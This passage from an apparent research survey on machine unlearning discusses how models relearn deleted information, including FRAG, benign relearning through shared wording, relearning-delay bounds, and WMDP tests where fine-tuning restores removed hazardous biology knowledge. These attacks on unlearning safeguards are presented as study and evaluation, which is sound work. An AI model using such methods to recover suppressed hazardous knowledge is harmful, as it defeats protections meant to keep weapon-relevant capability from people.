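Fine-tuning with weight decay unlearns slowly, as the linear theory predicts, and fine-tuning without it did not unlearn at all. Noise works within a single pass, but test accuracy is still about four points lower after the further training. Neither method fully passes the control, because both end well above the retrained model's accuracy of just under 50%. Across all the methods, those that resisted relearning best had the lowest test accuracy.

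### Which weights moved

Moving the weights a large distance doesn't guarantee that the right information has gone. In the three-weight example, subtracting (1, 1, 0) moves the weights by about 1.41, and fine-tuning on the retained example undoes the change completely. Setting the third weight to zero moves them by only 0.67, but the retained example doesn't use that weight, so fine-tuning on that example can't restore it.

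Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, make this argument for language models. As in linear regression, training can't change a weight whose input is zero on all the training texts. They measure where an unlearning method made its changes with the forget-retain alignment gap, or FRAG. For each weight, they calculate

forget importance = |weight| × (input size on forget texts) / (input size on retained texts)

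retained importance = |weight| × (input size on retained texts) / (input size on forget texts),

with a tiny constant added to each denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Then

FRAG = cos(forget importance, squared change) − cos(retained importance, squared change).

Here cos is the cosine similarity between two lists of numbers. It is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if they don't overlap. In the example, zeroing the third weight scores about 1 and subtracting (1, 1, 0) scores about −0.7. FRAG therefore ranks the two changes correctly, while distance reverses their order.

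They tested it on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictitious authors, and measured recovery by extraction strength, the share of a deleted answer that the model can complete after receiving the beginning, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The table gives averages over three forget-set sizes for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Each column on the right shows the result after one more pass of training on the named data.

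| Model | Before further training | Retained set | Forget set | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.081 | 0.071 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.086 | 0.284 | 0.153 | 0.401 |
| NPO | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.197 | 0.331 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.420 | 0.742 |
| Forget-retain pruning | 0.055 | 0.079 | 0.071 | 0.104 |

The retrained model learned very little from one pass over the forget set, but the same pass quadrupled the RMU model's extraction strength. Most of what the RMU model regained must already have been in its weights.

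Chen and colleagues propose forget-retain pruning, which zeroes weights that matter to the forget set but not much to the retained set. It resisted relearning best, but its general usefulness score was 0.384, compared with 0.596 for the retrained model. A gentler version scored 0.494 but recovered more of the removed information.

Across 30 unlearned models, the rank correlation with recovery after training on both sets was −0.78 for FRAG and −0.36 for distance. A perfect predictor would have a correlation of −1, since higher values of either measure should mean less recovery. Excluding the models made by the paper's own method, the correlations were −0.74 for FRAG and −0.10 for distance.

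FRAG is less precise than these figures suggest. In the averages for the 1-billion-parameter model, it ranks the four methods that change nearly all the weights exactly backwards, with RMU scoring highest of the four and recovering the most. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that FRAG separates such methods only coarsely. It seems mainly to distinguish them from methods that edit a few selected weights.

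Siddiqui and colleagues have a stronger case against using distance alone. They added random noise to a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. This moved the model almost as far as pruning had, but hardly changed its accuracy on the cybersecurity questions it was supposed to forget. Further training didn't raise that accuracy, but only because the noise had removed so little. Distance is therefore informative only for models that have already passed a test of forgetting, which is how Siddiqui and colleagues mostly use it.

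### Shared wording

Language models can also relearn deleted answers from data that contain none of them, which researchers call benign relearning. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue that shared syntax between the new and deleted data matters more than a shared topic, which is a common explanation for the effect.

In their main experiment, a Llama model unlearned ten of TOFU's 200 authors, and they tested whether it could still give those authors' full names. They then fine-tuned it on one of two datasets. The first had other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The second asked for the full names of retained authors, in nearly the same words as the deleted questions. They measured the similarity of two sentences as

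1 − (character edits needed to turn one into the other) / (length of the longer sentence).

The average similarity to the deleted questions was 0.23 for the same-topic data and 0.45 for the same-wording data.

After 50 steps of gradient ascent, fine-tuning on the same-topic data brought back no names, even though that data mentions the authors by name. Fine-tuning on the same-wording data brought names back within a few updates, and after SCRUB it restored all of them. A retrained model recovered no names from either dataset at any step tested, so the names must have come from the unlearned model's weights.

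Yoon and colleagues explain this by separating each answer into a template, such as "The author's full name is", and the name itself. Unlearning made the template much less likely but had a smaller effect on the name. Training on similar sentences restores the template, which also brings back the name. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a compatible theory that unlearning changes a model's outputs but may leave the underlying knowledge intact. The theory covers knowledge from fine-tuning but not from pretraining.

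If the template is the problem, varying it should help. Yoon and colleagues had another language model paraphrase the deleted questions before unlearning, which reduced the questions' similarity to the same-wording data from 0.45 to 0.22. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the paraphrases, no names came back. The model also kept more of its knowledge of the retained authors.

The evidence for syntax is weaker outside this experiment. In an earlier benchmark, models recovered more after training on data closer to the deleted topic, but the datasets differed in size, so some models received more updates than others. When Yoon and colleagues equalized the number of updates, most of the difference disappeared. In a test on Harry Potter trivia, even Latin filler text caused about as much recovery as passages about Harry. Yoon and colleagues note that all the datasets in that test had similar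 syntax scores, between 0.18 and 0.19. But Latin filler shares little syntax with English questions, so a simpler explanation may be that almost any training can undo a shallow suppression.

### How long relearning takes

A model that still contains information about the forget set should also relearn it faster when trained on it directly. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* measures the delay in relearning by training the unlearned model on the forget set and adding up, over the whole run, how far its error is above the final level.

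For a strongly convex loss and gradient descent with a suitable step size, the paper proves that

delay ≤ κ × (forget loss after unlearning − lowest possible forget loss),

where κ is the condition number, as in the bounds of Regehr and colleagues. Each step removes at least a fraction 1/κ of the remaining excess loss, and adding up what remains at every step gives at most κ times the starting excess. If the excess is 2 and κ is 50, the delay is at most 100. The full delay covers an infinite run, but stopping after K steps leaves an error that shrinks exponentially with K.

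The paper uses the bound to design a method that raises both factors, using gradient ascent to raise the loss and noise plus weight decay to raise the condition number κ. However, the bound is only an upper limit on relearning time. Guaranteed resistance would require a minimum delay, and the theorem's minimum is zero. In an overparameterized linear model without weight decay, κ is infinite, so the theorem gives no upper limit either.

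A longer relearning delay isn't always better. The retrained model may learn typical images quickly because it has already seen similar ones. An unlearned model that takes much longer differs from the retrained model in a way an attacker could notice, so matching the retrained model's delay would be a better goal than maximizing the delay.

In tests on TinyImageNet, the versions of the method that use noise had long delays before relearning and accuracy close to that of a retrained model. The researchers also wanted to stop Stable Diffusion, an image generator, from producing unsafe images. But there, adding both gradient ascent and noise to existing unlearning methods shortened the delay by about 4%, so the models relearned slightly faster. The paper attributes this to the Adam optimizer, which the theorem doesn't cover.

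### Hazardous knowledge

Some developers use unlearning to remove knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system. Relearning is a serious problem for this use because anyone with the weights can continue training the model. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) tested how well three unlearning methods, including their own K-FADE, withstand relearning.

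K-FADE raises the loss on the forget set while changing the model's outputs on the retained set as little as possible. Each step is

new weights = old weights + η × G⁻¹ × (gradient of the forget loss),

where η is the step size and G measures how strongly changes to the weights affect the output probabilities on retained texts. Multiplying by G⁻¹ makes the step large in directions that barely affect those outputs and small in the others. This resembles the Newton step that Guo and colleagues certify for linear models. G is far too large to store for a language model, so K-FADE approximates it with much smaller matrices, and it comes with no formal guarantee.

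On WMDP, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, K-FADE reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's biology accuracy from 64.3% to 30.1%, where guessing would give 25%. The model's accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell by only about one point. The other two methods, RMU and ELM, caused about as much forgetting but changed the model's answers to ordinary instructions more.

After a short training run on related scientific papers, models unlearned with any of the three methods regained nearly all of their lost accuracy in biology. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text completely undid RMU and ELM, and affected K-FADE least. The test has no control model retrained without the biology data, because nobody can list every document the model learned biology from. Some of the recovery after training on related papers could therefore be new learning, but this is less plausible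 for Wikipedia text.

McKinney and colleagues also tried reapplying the original removal after the further training:

restored weights = fine-tuned weights + (unlearned weights − original weights).

Reapplying the unlearning update after fine-tuning restored some of the forgetting, even in models that had trained on part of the forget set, and it worked better with K-FADE than with the other methods. A company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its own servers could do this after every run with little computation. It offers no protection once the weights are public, since people who download them have no reason to reapply the update.

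Other methods do better in their own papers' tests. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that its method, JensUn, kept accuracy on a set of deleted facts at 3% after fine-tuning on either unrelated or retained data, while the next best method reached 23%. When the new training data included the deleted facts for two of five topics, accuracy on the other three rose to 15% after a long run. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) tests a different method on hazardous knowledge and finds slower recovery than with competing methods. Accuracy on that knowledge still rises substantially with more training, and the paper says the method delays recovery but does not prevent it.

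### Repair can undo removal

Siddiqui and colleagues used fine-tuning on the retained set as an attack, but most unlearning methods use the same procedure for repair. Training that restores accuracy can therefore also bring back what the removal step suppressed. In the TOFU experiment, gradient ascent had reduced the model's usefulness score to 0.199. One pass over the retained set raised it to 0.598, about the same as retraining, but also more than tripled the extraction strength of the deleted answers.

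Repair is more likely to bring the removed information back if the removal step mainly disturbed weights that the model also uses for the retained data. Repair tends to restore those weights, and the forget set's influence with them. It has little effect if the removal step took information out of weights that the model hardly uses for the retained data.

An operator who tests forgetting right after the removal step, or after a brief repair, may get a good result that doesn't last. The operator should test once accuracy on the retained data has stopped improving, and again after some additional training, using a retrained model as the control if one is available.

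### What a certificate covers

Most of the methods that failed these tests have no certificate. An (ε, δ) certificate still holds after later fine-tuning, as *Certified Unlearning in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026) states. If the certified model and its reference, which serves as the retrained control, receive the same further training, the probability that the certified model recovers a deleted name is at most e^ε times the reference's, plus δ. This bound is useful only when ε is small.

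This protection applies to the noisy fine-tuning of Koloskova and colleagues and, for convex losses, to the methods of Guo and colleagues and of Neel and colleagues. It also applies to the block-wise version by Dolgova and Stich if their estimate of the distance between the original and retrained models is correct. Siddiqui and colleagues also added noise and then fine-tuned, but their method has no certificate because they did not bound that distance or match the noise to it.

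A certificate limits only what the unlearned model carries over from the forget set, not what it learns from new training data. If someone fine-tuned both the unlearned model and the reference model on the deleted scans, on copies of them, or on answers saved from the original model, the two models would stay close to each other, but both would contain information about the scans.

Related data in the retained set cause the same difficulty. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues point out that work on unlearning usually assumes, often implicitly, that the forgotten and retained data have no known dependencies. A patient who withdraws one scan may have another in the retained set under a different record number, and any model trained on that set can learn about the patient from it. The assumption is even less realistic for hazardous knowledge, because ordinary textbooks and papers cover much of the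 same science.
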